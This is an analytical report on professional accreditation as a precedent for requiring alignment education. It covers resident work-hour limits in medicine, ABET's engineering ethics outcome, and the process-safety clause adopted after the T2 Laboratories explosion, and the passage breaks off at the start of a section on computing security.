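ACGME's rules on working hours are much more exact. Long shifts tire doctors, who then pay less attention and make worse decisions. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) describes how the limits changed. In 2003 ACGME limited residents to 24 hours at a stretch, plus up to six more for specific duties. In 2011 it introduced a 16-hour limit for first-year residents, which it later withdrew. The weekly limit is 80 hours for American residents and 48 under European rules.

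Compliance with a limit on working hours is easy to judge. A resident who arrives at 7 a.m. on Monday and leaves at 2 p.m. on Tuesday has worked 31 hours, which is over the 2003 limit in every hospital and specialty. A reviewer needs only those times to judge compliance, but has to assess the quality of the teaching to judge an ethics course.

Checking residents' working hours costs money and can have side effects. According to *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, some programmes had to buy electronic systems and assign staff to review the records. In the same paper, emergency medicine educators complain of a "clock punching" mentality. Residents may stay late with a very sick patient, but they have to document the reason, which can feel like a punishment for doing the right thing. The records may also be inaccurate, since a resident who reports too many hours could put the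 programme's accreditation at risk.

### Shorter shifts and patient safety

ACGME's limits on working hours came into force before there was strong evidence about their effects, as *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* points out. The paper sets out the plan for iCOMPARE, one of two large randomised trials that later tested the limits.

In iCOMPARE, researchers randomly divided 63 internal medicine programmes into two groups for the 2015–16 academic year. One group followed the 2011 rules, while the other had no limit on shift length and no compulsory time off between shifts. The researchers compared how much the death rate among older patients changed in each group from the year before.

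30-day mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the programmes with standard rules. The researchers had decided in advance to accept flexible hours if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than one percentage point. Flexible hours narrowly passed this test, because the upper end of the estimate was 0.93 points, but several extra deaths per 1,000 patients remain possible. Flexible hours did not pass the same test for readmission within 30 days or for unusually long hospital stays.

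FIRST, the other trial, tested flexible hours in surgical training programmes. Daitch and colleagues list it among the studies that found no relationship between shorter shifts and complications. Surgical residents with flexible hours were less satisfied with their rest and time away from the hospital, but they were no less satisfied with their jobs and did not report more fatigue that affected safety.

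Studies that compared death rates before and after a rule change look more favourable to shorter shifts. When Daitch and colleagues combined 25 studies, the odds of death within 30 days were 11% lower with shorter shifts, for both surgical and non-surgical patients. But treatments improve over time, so deaths could have fallen without any change in hours. When the researchers left out studies longer than five years, the benefit for non-surgical patients disappeared. The randomised trials showed no benefit either. Most of the 108 studies in the full review had a high risk of bias, so the combined figures are much less reliable than their precision suggests.

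The evidence on errors is also mixed. Daitch and colleagues cite two randomised trials and one other study in which residents in intensive care made fewer serious errors on shorter shifts. However, a 2020 trial by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues in children's intensive care units found more serious errors on the shorter schedule. Residents on that schedule each looked after more patients, which may explain the result.

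Several things could hide or cancel out any benefit to patients from shorter shifts. Shorter shifts require more handovers, and the next doctor may not learn everything the last one knew. A hospital that shortens shifts without hiring anyone also has to fit the same work into fewer hours. Most errors do not kill the patient, partly because a nurse, pharmacist or senior doctor may notice them in time, so death rates are a poor way to detect a change in residents' mistakes.

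The rule may also have done little to reduce fatigue. Penn Medicine reported that first-year residents in iCOMPARE averaged about seven hours of sleep a day, and that those on longer shifts slept no less than the others. If limiting shifts doesn't give doctors more sleep, we have little reason to expect it to make patients safer.

Residents seem to have gained more than patients. Daitch and colleagues cite research by Weaver and colleagues that linked the 2011 limits to 24% fewer car crashes among first-year residents and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments. The limits affect these outcomes more directly than they affect patients' deaths, because a tired resident driving home has no colleague to catch a mistake.

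Critics of the limits feared that doctors would learn less in fewer hours. Most of the studies of test scores that Daitch and colleagues reviewed found no significant change. Results for surgical experience varied, and many studies found that residents performed fewer operations. Daitch and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Jena, Schoemaker and Bhattacharya, which found that doctors who had trained under reduced hours had no worse patient outcomes after residency.

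## Ethics as a required outcome of engineering degrees

In 1996 ABET approved Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000), which made ethics one of eleven outcomes for every accredited engineering degree. An alignment outcome would probably work similarly, with each department free to decide how to teach and assess it.

Researchers have studied EC2000 unusually closely. When Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues (2007) wrote *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*, they knew of no earlier systematic research on how accreditation affects both teaching and learning. Their surveys suggest that engineering courses changed and that graduates felt better prepared. Later tests of what students know about ethics are much less encouraging.

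### From course lists to outcomes

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's criteria dictated what an engineering degree contained. *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* (Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues, 2006) reports that by the early 1990s employers were complaining that new engineers had strong technical skills but communicated badly, worked poorly in teams and did not appreciate the social side of engineering problems. Deans of engineering replied that ABET's rigid rules on courses and credit hours stopped them from fixing this, and some suggested that the field needed a different accreditor.

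ABET responded with three workshops in 1994, attended by more than 125 people from universities, industry and government. EC2000, which came out of these discussions, gave departments more freedom over their courses but required them to define what students should learn, measure whether they had learned it, and use the results to improve the programme. The deans therefore got the freedom they wanted in exchange for accepting the new outcomes. An accreditor that only added alignment to a full curriculum would have less to offer them.

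ABET tried out the new criteria in 1996–97, let programmes choose between the old and new criteria from 1998 to 2000, and made the new ones compulsory in 2001.

The ethics outcome originally required "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". Earlier criteria had mentioned ethics only in passing, according to Martin, writing for the European Society for Engineering Education. But EC2000's new ethics requirement replaced half a year of compulsory humanities and social sciences, according to the ethics scholar Joseph Herkert, cited in Electronic Design's *Should Engineering Students Take Ethics?* Those courses might have helped students learn ethics. The article also cites surveys from around that time in which nearly 70% of institutions with ABET-accredited degrees had no ethics-related course requirement for all students.

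ABET later cut the eleven outcomes to seven. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) requires graduates to have "an ability to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and to make informed judgements that consider the global, economic, environmental and societal effects of their work. A separate outcome covers public health, safety and welfare in design. The criteria require at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering topics, but set no minimum for ethics.

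Engineering educators disagreed about the shorter list. In *Learning Outcomes*, Larson, McKean and Cramer thought the original eleven outcomes had improved engineering education but were difficult to use, and they opposed adding more. ASEE Prism's *ABET Changes* objected that the new ethics outcome put too much into one sentence. It argued that testing students' judgement would take an advanced course in engineering ethics, and that even then nobody could be sure of a student's ability until that student faced a real dilemma at work.

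### What departments changed

In 2002 ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether EC2000 was working. The resulting study, *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006), covered seven engineering disciplines at 40 institutions. It compared 5,494 graduates from 1994, before the new criteria, with 4,330 from 2004. It also surveyed 1,243 teachers, 147 programme heads and 1,622 employers.

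At least three quarters of chairs reported more emphasis on communication, teamwork, design and several other skills. Between half and two thirds of teachers were making more use of methods such as group work, design projects and case studies. Most programmes had kept their emphasis on mathematics and science. Ethics is not listed among the skills that that many chairs reported emphasising more, although chairs and teachers reported more emphasis on nearly all the professional skills in EC2000.

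It is less clear how much of this ABET caused. Among chairs, 70% said ABET had at least a moderate influence on curriculum changes, but only 28% of teachers agreed. Teachers were more likely to credit themselves (82%) or student feedback (54%). Chairs may have overestimated ABET's influence because they deal with accreditation directly, and teachers may have underestimated it because they might not know when a chair's request, such as to add a case study, began with ABET.

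Lattuca and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. After accounting for other pressures, they found that ABET was associated with every kind of course change they measured in teachers' answers, and with two of the three kinds of programme change in chairs' answers. ABET therefore probably had some influence. But the analysis relies on people's opinions, often given years later, about why they changed their teaching.

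### How prepared graduates felt

Graduates rated their own abilities at the time they finished their degrees, on a scale from 1 (no ability) to 5 (high ability). The class of 2004 rated itself higher on average than the class of 1994 on all nine measures. The table shows the four largest differences and the smallest, adjusted for students' backgrounds and the type of institution. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary.

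| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.47 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.07 |

A difference of 0.46 is moderate, and means that a typical 2004 graduate felt about as well prepared in ethics as someone at the 68th percentile of the class of 1994. Graduates' ratings of their own preparation in mathematics and science also rose slightly, which is some evidence against the fear, held by some teachers, that the new outcomes would take time away from technical subjects.

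Yet the 2004 graduates answered the survey as they were finishing their degrees, whereas the 1994 graduates had to remember how capable they had been ten years earlier. An engineer who has spent a decade dealing with clients, regulators and budgets may realise how little a new graduate understands about society or professional duty. That would lower the 1994 ratings even if the two classes had been equally able. Hindsight probably cannot explain the whole difference, because a general tendency to underrate one's younger self would have lowered the ratings for mathematics too. But work experience may well change engineers' view of their earlier ethical understanding more than their view of their earlier mathematical ability.

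Lattuca and colleagues defend self-ratings as a way to compare groups. They cite earlier research that found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between people's ratings of their own skills and their scores on objective tests, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, their examples of these tests are general academic ones, such as the test for admission to graduate school. Students get regular feedback on their mathematics from marked homework, but may never learn that they overlooked an ethical problem.

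The researchers had planned a stronger test, comparing scores from 1996 and 2004 on the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, the usual first step towards an engineering licence, but they could not get permission to use the scores. ABET also paid for and published the study, so it had an interest in a good result, although the researchers did report findings that were awkward for ABET, including those from employers.

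Employers saw modest improvements in teamwork, communication and the ability to learn. But barely half thought new engineers adequately understood the organisational, cultural and environmental context of their work, and on average employers thought this understanding had got somewhat worse over the previous seven to ten years. Graduates had reported their largest gain in a closely related area. The two groups were not answering quite the same question, since "organisational context" includes matters such as how a company sets its budgets. Employers were also relying on memory, and the survey's response rate is unknown. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to treat graduates' confidence as proof of competence.

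### Programmes that postponed the new rules

The gradual introduction of EC2000 made a better comparison possible. Of the 203 programmes in the Penn State sample, 48 chose to have their next review under the old rules, which postponed their first EC2000 review until 2004–06. If EC2000 reviews caused the improvement in teaching, students in these 48 programmes should have been behind students in the others in 2004.

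Volkwein and colleagues found that students' experiences and outcomes in 2004 were surprisingly uniform across programmes that had adopted the new rules early, on time or late. The same groups of programmes had differed on most measures in 1994. The researchers concluded that accreditation was starting to guarantee a consistent standard.

Programmes that postponed their review may have prepared for it early, in which case EC2000 contributed to their progress. Or perhaps every department was responding to the same complaints from employers and would have changed without ABET. Uniform results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need similar programmes that never expected to face the new criteria, but ABET applied the criteria to every engineering degree it accredited.

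### What students know about ethics

Finelli, Holsapple and colleagues (2012) later tested students' knowledge directly in *An Assessment of Engineering Students' Curricular and Co-Curricular Experiences*. Their survey of 3,914 engineering students at 18 American institutions included five multiple-choice ethics questions in the style of the licensing examination. Only 9% answered all five correctly, yet 86% were satisfied with the quality of their ethics education. A department that relied on student satisfaction would therefore have learned little about what its students knew. About 23% of the students invited took part, and those interested in ethics may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

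The survey also showed how departments were meeting the requirement. Most students (84%) had heard a professor present on ethics, and the same share had encountered it in an introductory engineering course. Among students in their third year or later, 53% had studied ethics in an advanced engineering course and 29% in a final design project, though some had not yet reached that stage of their degree. Departments seem to have taught ethics mainly through early lectures, before students knew enough engineering to face a realistic dilemma. A department could likewise cover alignment in one first-year talk and never have students look for faults in the models they later train.

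Two years after the first survey, Harding, Carpenter and Finelli (2013), in *Two Years Later*, questioned 450 of the younger students again. Their average score on the five knowledge questions rose only from 2.94 to 3.02, which could easily be due to chance. They improved more on a test of moral reasoning, which asks people to rank the considerations that matter most in a series of dilemmas. The average rose from 33.0 to 38.2, or 0.36 standard deviations. But moral reasoning tends to improve at this age anyway, and the study had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching. Harding and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether courses or growing up caused the improvement.

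*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) followed 226 students at four universities over a longer period, from their first semester in 2015 to their final year in 2019. Their average score on eight knowledge questions about ethics and professional judgement rose from 5.57 to 5.91, a gain of about a third of a question. The researchers take this as a sign that ethics teaching has a modest effect. That is plausible, but this study also had no comparison group of students who weren't taught ethics.

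The evidence that more teaching produces better results is weak. Barry, in *Methods of incorporating understanding of professional and ethical responsibility*, obtained the kind of licensing-examination data that the Penn State team had been refused. Barry interviewed staff from 23 engineering programmes at nine public universities in the south-eastern United States and read 49 of the self-studies that departments had written for ABET. The interviews and self-studies showed how many courses on ethics and professionalism each programme required and when the number changed. Barry then compared these requirements with students' scores on the ethics section of the examination between 1996 and 2005.

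The amount of required teaching was related to the scores, but programmes with more compulsory content did not always do better. Barry suggests that the quality of the teaching may matter more than the quantity, although the study did not measure quality. Barry also urges ABET to give departments more detailed feedback on each outcome.

Barry and Whitener (2011) reanalysed the data in *How do Civil, Electrical, and Mechanical Engineering Students Compare?*, using nearly 10,000 examination results. A student's university, discipline, required courses and examination date together explained only about 8% of the variation in ethics scores. The number of required courses explained almost none of it. The date mattered most, but the paper gives no averages for the periods before and after programmes changed their curriculum, so it does not show whether scores rose or fell.

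These results may not hold for all engineering students, because just over half of the students in the data were civil engineers. A short multiple-choice section can also leave out much of what a good course teaches, such as how to raise a concern with a manager. Even so, the findings are a reason not to measure an ethics or alignment requirement in hours. An accreditor that required a whole course might get no better results than one that required a few well-taught exercises.

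### Concern for the public

Knowing the rules is of little use if an engineer does not care about the people they protect. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College in 2003. EC2000 had been compulsory for two years by then, so these students should have benefited from the ethics outcome.

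The students' concern for the public fell during their degrees. In their first year, they rated the importance of public engagement to a successful career at 4.35 out of 5 on average, but by their third year the rating had dropped to 3.89. Most of the drop came from two of the three questions behind this score, one about understanding the consequences of technology and the other about understanding how people use machines. Their rating of the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19. On a separate four-point scale, their personal commitment to helping others and improving society fell from 2.90 to 2.72 by the fourth year.

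Cech blames the programmes, which students thought put less emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities than on technical subjects. Students who saw more emphasis on the non-technical subjects in their first year tended to lose less of their concern later. However, the link was weak, as Cech's statistical models explained only about 4–6% of the variation in how much students changed. Students who already cared about ethics may also have been quicker to notice it in their courses.

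Cech later extended the research to 326 people and followed them until 18 months after graduation. The slides for Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* again show a relationship between students' early view of their programme and their later beliefs. But a summary of that work, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, notes that students' beliefs varied little between the four schools, even though some schools emphasised social questions more than others. If a programme's emphasis had a strong effect, one would expect the beliefs of students at those schools to differ noticeably.

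Howland and colleagues repeated part of Cech's survey and found no decline. They asked 278 students four very similar questions, and the average score hardly changed between the first year (2.97) and the last (2.95). Students ranked health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering work every time they were asked. By their final year, more of them disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

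The results may differ because Howland and colleagues studied other universities more than ten years later, and their students had volunteered for a survey about ethics and social responsibility. The researchers also point out that the 2016 presidential election and national arguments about race took place during the study and may have made students more interested in public affairs. The decline Cech found is therefore not an inevitable result of studying engineering. But neither study can show what the ethics requirement contributed, because both began after it took effect.

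Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, plan to put Cech's questions to students at five California State University campuses every year from autumn 2025. These campuses have many more students from low-income families than the schools in Cech's study. The paper describes the method but reports no results yet.

### From the classroom to the workplace

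The only behaviour these studies measured was students' self-reported conduct at university. In the follow-up by Harding and colleagues, 64.9% of students admitted to cheating at least once in college, 14 percentage points more than two years earlier. Part of the rise may reflect the extra time they had to cheat. Over the same two years, the share who did voluntary work rose from 50% to 61%. The students' moral reasoning also improved, but they did not become more honest about their coursework.

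Copying a problem set is very different from hiding a fault in a bridge, but Howland and colleagues cite research that links dishonesty at university with dishonesty at work, in both engineering and business. Such a link could exist because some people are more dishonest than others in any setting, and it would not show that an ethics course changes them.

None of these studies examined the work of practising engineers. Cech's survey continued after graduation but asked about beliefs, and the employers in the Penn State study gave general impressions of recent recruits. Medical researchers have compared doctors' examination scores with their patients' deaths, using hospital records that show who treated whom. Engineers usually work in teams, and a poor design may take years to fail, so tracing a failure to one person's education is much harder. The same difficulty would arise with a large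 AI model, which may be the work of hundreds of people with very different training.

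## Chemical hazards in the curriculum after the T2 Laboratories explosion

In October 2011, after a December 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, ABET approved a requirement that chemical engineering degrees cover the hazards of chemical processes. This is the closest precedent for adding technical safety content to a degree, because students learn how a system can fail and how to identify those failures in advance. More departments have taught the subject since the explosion, but the increase began before ABET acted, and no known study shows whether the teaching has prevented accidents.

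### The runaway reaction

A chemist and a chemical engineer owned T2, which employed 12 people and made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone. It later tested T2's recipe in a laboratory to find the cause of the explosion.

According to CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the first step was to heat sodium metal with an organic compound in a solvent. At about 350°F (177°C) the sodium and the compound reacted, as intended, and gave off heat. Water in a jacket around the reactor was supposed to carry this heat away. On 19 December the cooling failed, and T2 had no emergency water supply. The mixture grew hotter, so it reacted faster and gave off more heat. Above about 390°F the sodium also began to react with the solvent, a reaction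 that released far more energy.

The reactor exploded ten minutes after an operator had asked a colleague to call the owners about a cooling problem. The explosion had the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT and killed one of the owners and three other workers. It injured another 32 people, 28 of whom worked at nearby businesses.

The owners probably did not know about the second reaction. The chemist had tested the process in a one-litre glass vessel but never heated it above 380°F, ten degrees below the point where the second reaction begins. The small vessel also needed no cooling, but a large reactor loses heat more slowly because it has much less surface area for its volume. An engineer trained in reactive hazards would know to test above the planned temperature and not to assume that small-scale results would hold in a large reactor.

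T2 also had warnings from its first ten batches, three of which heated up unexpectedly, but the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger, apparently without a new hazard analysis. A design consultant had advised a hazard and operability study, but CSB found no evidence that T2 did one. In such a study, a team asks what would happen if each temperature, pressure or flow departed from its planned value.

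### The case for changing degrees

CSB named T2's failure to recognise the hazard as the root cause. The engineer had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and served on a board that advised the university on its chemical engineering curriculum, but neither owner had worked with reactive processes before. CSB also found that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically address reactive hazards. In September 2009 it recommended that ABET and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the profession's main society, add awareness of these hazards to the degree requirements.

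Evidence on how many degree programs required process safety education was fairly limited. CSB cited a 2006 survey by the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University and reported that 11% of 180 departments required it. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2006 figure as 21% of the 102 departments that responded. Both percentages probably describe the same twenty or so departments, with CSB counting those that didn't respond as having no requirement.

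That survey did not ask specifically about reactive hazards, so CSB based its claim about them on a sample of curricula. In another survey a year after CSB's report, 74% of responding departments covered safety and runaway reactions in their courses on reaction kinetics. CSB may therefore have overstated the gap, although a department could have counted a single lecture as coverage.

Better education also might not have prevented the T2 explosion, since the owners had a consultant's advice and did not follow it. But someone who understood runaway reactions would have had more reason to take that advice seriously. The CSB had investigated four other runaway accidents since 1998 in which companies had failed to recognise the hazard. Including T2, the five accidents caused 10 deaths and more than 200 injuries.

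Regulation might have affected T2 sooner than a change to degree programs. The main federal rules on process safety did not cover the reaction that exploded, because they applied only to listed chemicals and large quantities of flammable ones. CSB had counted 167 serious reactive incidents between 1980 and mid-2001, and more than half involved chemicals outside those rules. In 2002 it urged two federal agencies to extend the rules, but by 2009 neither had fully done so. After the T2 explosion, CSB addressed its recommendations only to AIChE and ABET.

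### A seven-word requirement

AIChE proposed a change covering all chemical process hazards, although CSB's recommendation had mentioned only reactive ones. CSB (2012) praised the broader scope. ABET's program criteria now require students to learn to apply science to the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes".

Those seven words apply to every accredited engineering degree with "chemical", "biochemical", "biomolecular" or a similar term in its title. ABET first used them in its 2012–13 reviews. Full reviews are six years apart, so some departments would not have had one under the clause until 2017–18, about ten years after the explosion.

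Each department could decide how to comply. Under AIChE's guidelines for evaluators (2024), a department does not need a course in process safety, but it must identify the courses that cover process hazards, and students must consider hazards when they design a process. Teaching students to work safely in a laboratory isn't enough, since they could learn to wear goggles without learning how to size a relief valve.

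Evaluators also check the transcripts of recent graduates and record where the curriculum covered process hazards. They can do this from course titles and catalogue descriptions, which reveal little about what students learned.

Another weakness is that the clause requires departments to cover hazards but not to show that students can identify one. ABET limits program criteria in engineering to curriculum topics and faculty qualifications, so AIChE could not use them to make hazard analysis a student outcome. CSB therefore overstated the effect of the change by saying it would "require proficiency".

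More detailed advice was available, but it was voluntary. *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (Harding, Harding and Montagna) describes eight recommendations that the Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) programme published in February 2010. For example, graduates should be proficient in at least one method of identifying hazards and know how to make a design inherently safer, perhaps by storing less of a dangerous chemical. ABET's short clause was probably easier for departments to accept than this list would have been, but they could easily satisfy it with a few lectures, and the same would be true of a similar clause for alignment.

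### What departments taught afterwards

Surveys show a steady rise in the share of departments with a compulsory process safety course.

| Year | Departments that responded | Share with a required course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

In 2023, according to Ford and colleagues, 22% of departments taught process safety only in a required course, 46% taught it only as part of other courses, and 22% did both. A separate survey in 2022 found that 97% of departments covered process safety in capstone design, the large project near the end of the degree.

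The rise from 21% to 44% is probably too large to be explained by differences in who replied, but the smaller changes between surveys could be. Different departments answered each survey, and those with a process safety course may have been more likely to respond. In 2023 the organisers also emailed their own contacts, and 54% of respondents taught process safety themselves. Even so, the departments known to require a course that year taught about a third of all American chemical engineering graduates.

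Some departments may have made an existing elective compulsory rather than creating a new course. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of departments with an elective course fell from 23% to 9%, while the share with a required course rose by ten percentage points.

Results for individual subjects are mixed. In 2010, 25% of departments covered reactivity hazards in reaction kinetics, and in 2020 the topic appeared in 68% of kinetics courses. This is close to what the CSB had wanted. But safety, health and the environment appeared in 64% of material and energy balance courses in 2011 and in fewer than half in 2021. The surveys may have worded their questions differently, so neither change is reliable on its own.

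It is hard to say how much of the increase ABET caused. The 2012 survey came soon after the clause, so departments had little time to design and approve new courses in response. Interest had been growing since the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. AIChE set up its Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, and EC2000 later gave departments more freedom to change their courses. The T2 explosion and CSB's report could also have persuaded some departments directly.

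As with EC2000, researchers have no comparison group of similar American programmes outside the requirement. Ford and colleagues write that process safety education has developed similarly around the world, which suggests that much of the growth might have happened without it. However, *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (2026), a conference paper about one university's programme, lists ABET's criteria among the reasons to teach the subject. The clause probably persuaded some reluctant departments to teach process safety and made it harder for others to drop it, but the surveys cannot show how many.

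### A separate course or part of every course

Chemical engineering educators have argued for 30 years about whether process safety needs its own course. A separate course leaves time for detail and makes one person responsible for the subject. Spreading the material across the degree lets students see, for example, that they can also use the equations for a reaction's speed to predict when it will run away.

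Ford and colleagues asked departments the highest level they expected students to reach in each of ten process safety skills and nine skills in managing risk. At the lowest level, students remember or understand an idea. They then apply it or use it to analyse a problem, and at the highest level they evaluate or create a design. Departments could also say that they expected nothing.

Departments that taught process safety only within other courses expected the least of their students. They were more likely to expect nothing in a given skill, and they set lower levels for the skills they did teach. Departments with a required course expected more, and those that combined both approaches expected the most. Ford and colleagues had not foreseen the low expectations in departments without a separate course, since such departments could aim just as high.

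These are teachers' expectations, and nobody tested the students. Respondents in departments with a required course were also more likely to teach process safety themselves (36 of 42) than those in departments that spread it across the curriculum (12 of 44), and people who do not teach the subject may not know what their colleagues cover. Departments that used both approaches had larger graduating classes, averaging 83 students compared with 55, and may have had more staff and money.

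Still, the result fits what teachers said about their work. One complained that safety sometimes seemed "just 'added'" to courses, and another that students would need much more lecture time to reach the highest level. Safety can easily get little lecture time when all teachers share responsibility for it.

The main obstacle to a separate course is lack of room in the curriculum. Most required courses take three credit hours, and 24 respondents from departments without one said it was hard to fit process safety into the degree. One department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Making room may mean cutting something else, and one department dropped another required course to do so, according to a 2016 survey.

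Departments also struggle to decide when to teach hazard analysis. Students need to know some chemical engineering before they can analyse a plant's hazards, but they should learn to do so before they start the capstone project. A third-year course may therefore come too early, and a course in the final term comes too late. Most departments with a required course put it in the fourth year.

The evidence tentatively favours a separate course with practice in other subjects. That is also the most expensive arrangement, and ABET's clause does not require it.

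### Too few experienced teachers

Many lecturers in chemical engineering have never worked in a chemical plant. Six respondents from departments with a required course said the course was hard to staff, and about 20 other comments were about the need for industrial experience. One respondent said that most students found the topic boring and most faculty were not eager to teach it. Another doubted that a university could teach the operating side of process safety realistically, because students would learn it only when they worked in a plant.

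Ford and colleagues checked the LinkedIn and university profiles of respondents who taught process safety and concluded that the worry about experience was justified. Teachers in departments that only spread the topic across courses were more likely to have worked in industry than teachers of required courses. Among those who had worked in industry, however, the teachers of required courses had usually spent longer there. These profiles can be incomplete, and the sample included only 12 teachers from departments without a required course.

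Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the leading textbook and worked on the survey, said that complaints about staffing had not changed since 1990. Departments have partly made up for the shortage with guest speakers and mentors from industry, but a visiting engineer who describes one accident cannot mark students' hazard analyses every week.

ABET could set stricter rules on who teaches chemical engineering. Its criteria for construction engineering require at least one faculty member who has worked full-time in the industry and made decisions there, but its chemical engineering criteria have no such requirement.

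A revision that ABET released for comment in October 2025 would add a requirement that anyone teaching courses specific to the programme has had training in effective teaching within the previous six years. This might improve lectures, but it would not give faculty experience of a chemical plant. The revision would keep the hazards clause and list seven core subjects, including thermodynamics and process control.

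Comments on the proposed revision closed in June 2026, and ABET was due to decide that autumn. ABET's *Proposed Changes* does not yet record a decision. If ABET adopted the revision on schedule, evaluators would first apply it in 2027–28.

### Ready-made lessons

Departments could draw on existing training and teaching materials when ABET introduced its clause. Around 1990, companies and AIChE's safety centre began to run workshops for lecturers, with plant tours, talks by industrial experts and advice on teaching. The first suitable undergraduate textbook appeared at about the same time. SAChE started in 1992 with 37 member institutions and later produced 70 teaching modules.

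SAChE now offers online courses that lecturers can assign. In 2023, 63% of departments required at least one of the 36 courses available the year before, but only 9% required 16 or more. Students tended to take the easier courses. In 2022, the five introductory courses made up 36% of all completions, while the 18 least popular advanced courses made up 19%.

In *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, Ford, Aurand and colleagues examined whether departments that required SAChE modules also expected more of students. For the ten process safety skills, departments that required 6–15 modules were on average 9.4 percentage points more likely than departments that required none to expect students to apply or analyse what they had learned. At the highest level, where students evaluate or create designs, the difference was only one percentage point.

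The modules may have helped departments raise their expectations, or departments that already cared about process safety may have been more willing to assign them. Departments that relied on a required course used the most modules, while those that only spread the topic across the curriculum were the most likely to use none, so the modules did not simply replace specialist teaching.

An online course seems better suited to teaching facts and standard methods than design. At a panel discussion of the survey, one participant asked how students could learn process safety from modules alone, when real design problems are open-ended and need discussion. SAChE's materials made ABET's requirement easier to meet, but a department still needs someone who can challenge a student's design.

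Accident reports have also become teaching material. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of departments using CSB's videos in process safety courses rose from 68% to 89%, although the earlier figure also included elective courses. One of these videos is about T2. A teacher complained that such materials usually show only a company's failures, so students see little good practice.

### Whether accidents became rarer

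No published study appears to link the hazards clause to accident rates or to how well graduates analyse hazards at work. The closest evidence about practising engineers is a 2021 poll of readers of AIChE's magazine, cited by Ford and colleagues, in which 77% said their undergraduate education in process safety had been inadequate and 40% said they had received none. But the magazine did not separate recent graduates from those who had graduated decades earlier, so the poll cannot show whether the clause improved anything.

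Ordinary injury statistics would not help much either. Harding, Harding and Montagna report that chemical manufacturing had 1.4 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2013, compared with 2.0 in manufacturing overall. These figures include falls and other everyday accidents, which have little to do with reaction chemistry, so a company can have an excellent record on such injuries and still have a reactor explosion.

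Serious reactive accidents are a better measure, but they are rare. CSB counted 167 between 1980 and mid-2001, or about eight a year. Suppose that ten years after the clause, a quarter of working chemical engineers had trained under it, and that their training prevented a fifth of the accidents they would otherwise have caused. The total would fall by 5% (0.25 × 0.2), from eight accidents a year to 7.6. Researchers could not distinguish such a small change from chance, even if nothing else in the industry had changed.

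A test of graduates would give an answer much sooner. Researchers could give engineers from different graduation years the plans for a process like T2's and count how many asked what would happen if the cooling failed. They would need to account for work experience, since older engineers may have learned on the job what their degrees left out.

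## Security and ethics in computing degrees

Computing is the field closest to machine learning, and ABET already requires accredited computing degrees to cover security and ethics. The studies of chemical engineering only examine what departments teach, but in computing, researchers have also given students and professional programmers a realistic job and checked whether their software was secure. Students and freelancers mostly stored passwords unsafely unless the instructions told them to be careful.

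### How ABET treats the two subjects

In ABET's general criteria for computing, ethics is a student outcome, but security and the social effects of computing are only curriculum topics. A department therefore does not have to show that its graduates can write secure software. ABET also requires at least 30 credit hours of computing topics but reserves none of them for security.

For reviews in 2026–27, ABET added a comprehensive project to the general criteria. Students must build on their earlier advanced work and apply "professional dispositions", which ABET defines as behaviours desired in the workplace. The project could give students practice with a realistic security or ethics problem, but the criteria do not require one.

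*The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science* (Schilling, 2025) traces ABET's security requirement to the curriculum guides of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. The 2008 guide reported urgent requests from industry to make security compulsory for all computing graduates, and the 2013 guide made it a key subject area. ABET accepted a security criterion in 2017, and it took effect in 2019, eleven years after the 2008 guide. Some departments may not have had a full review under it until about 2025. Schilling calls security the newest core area in the criteria, which suggests that the ethics requirement is older.

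### What departments teach about security

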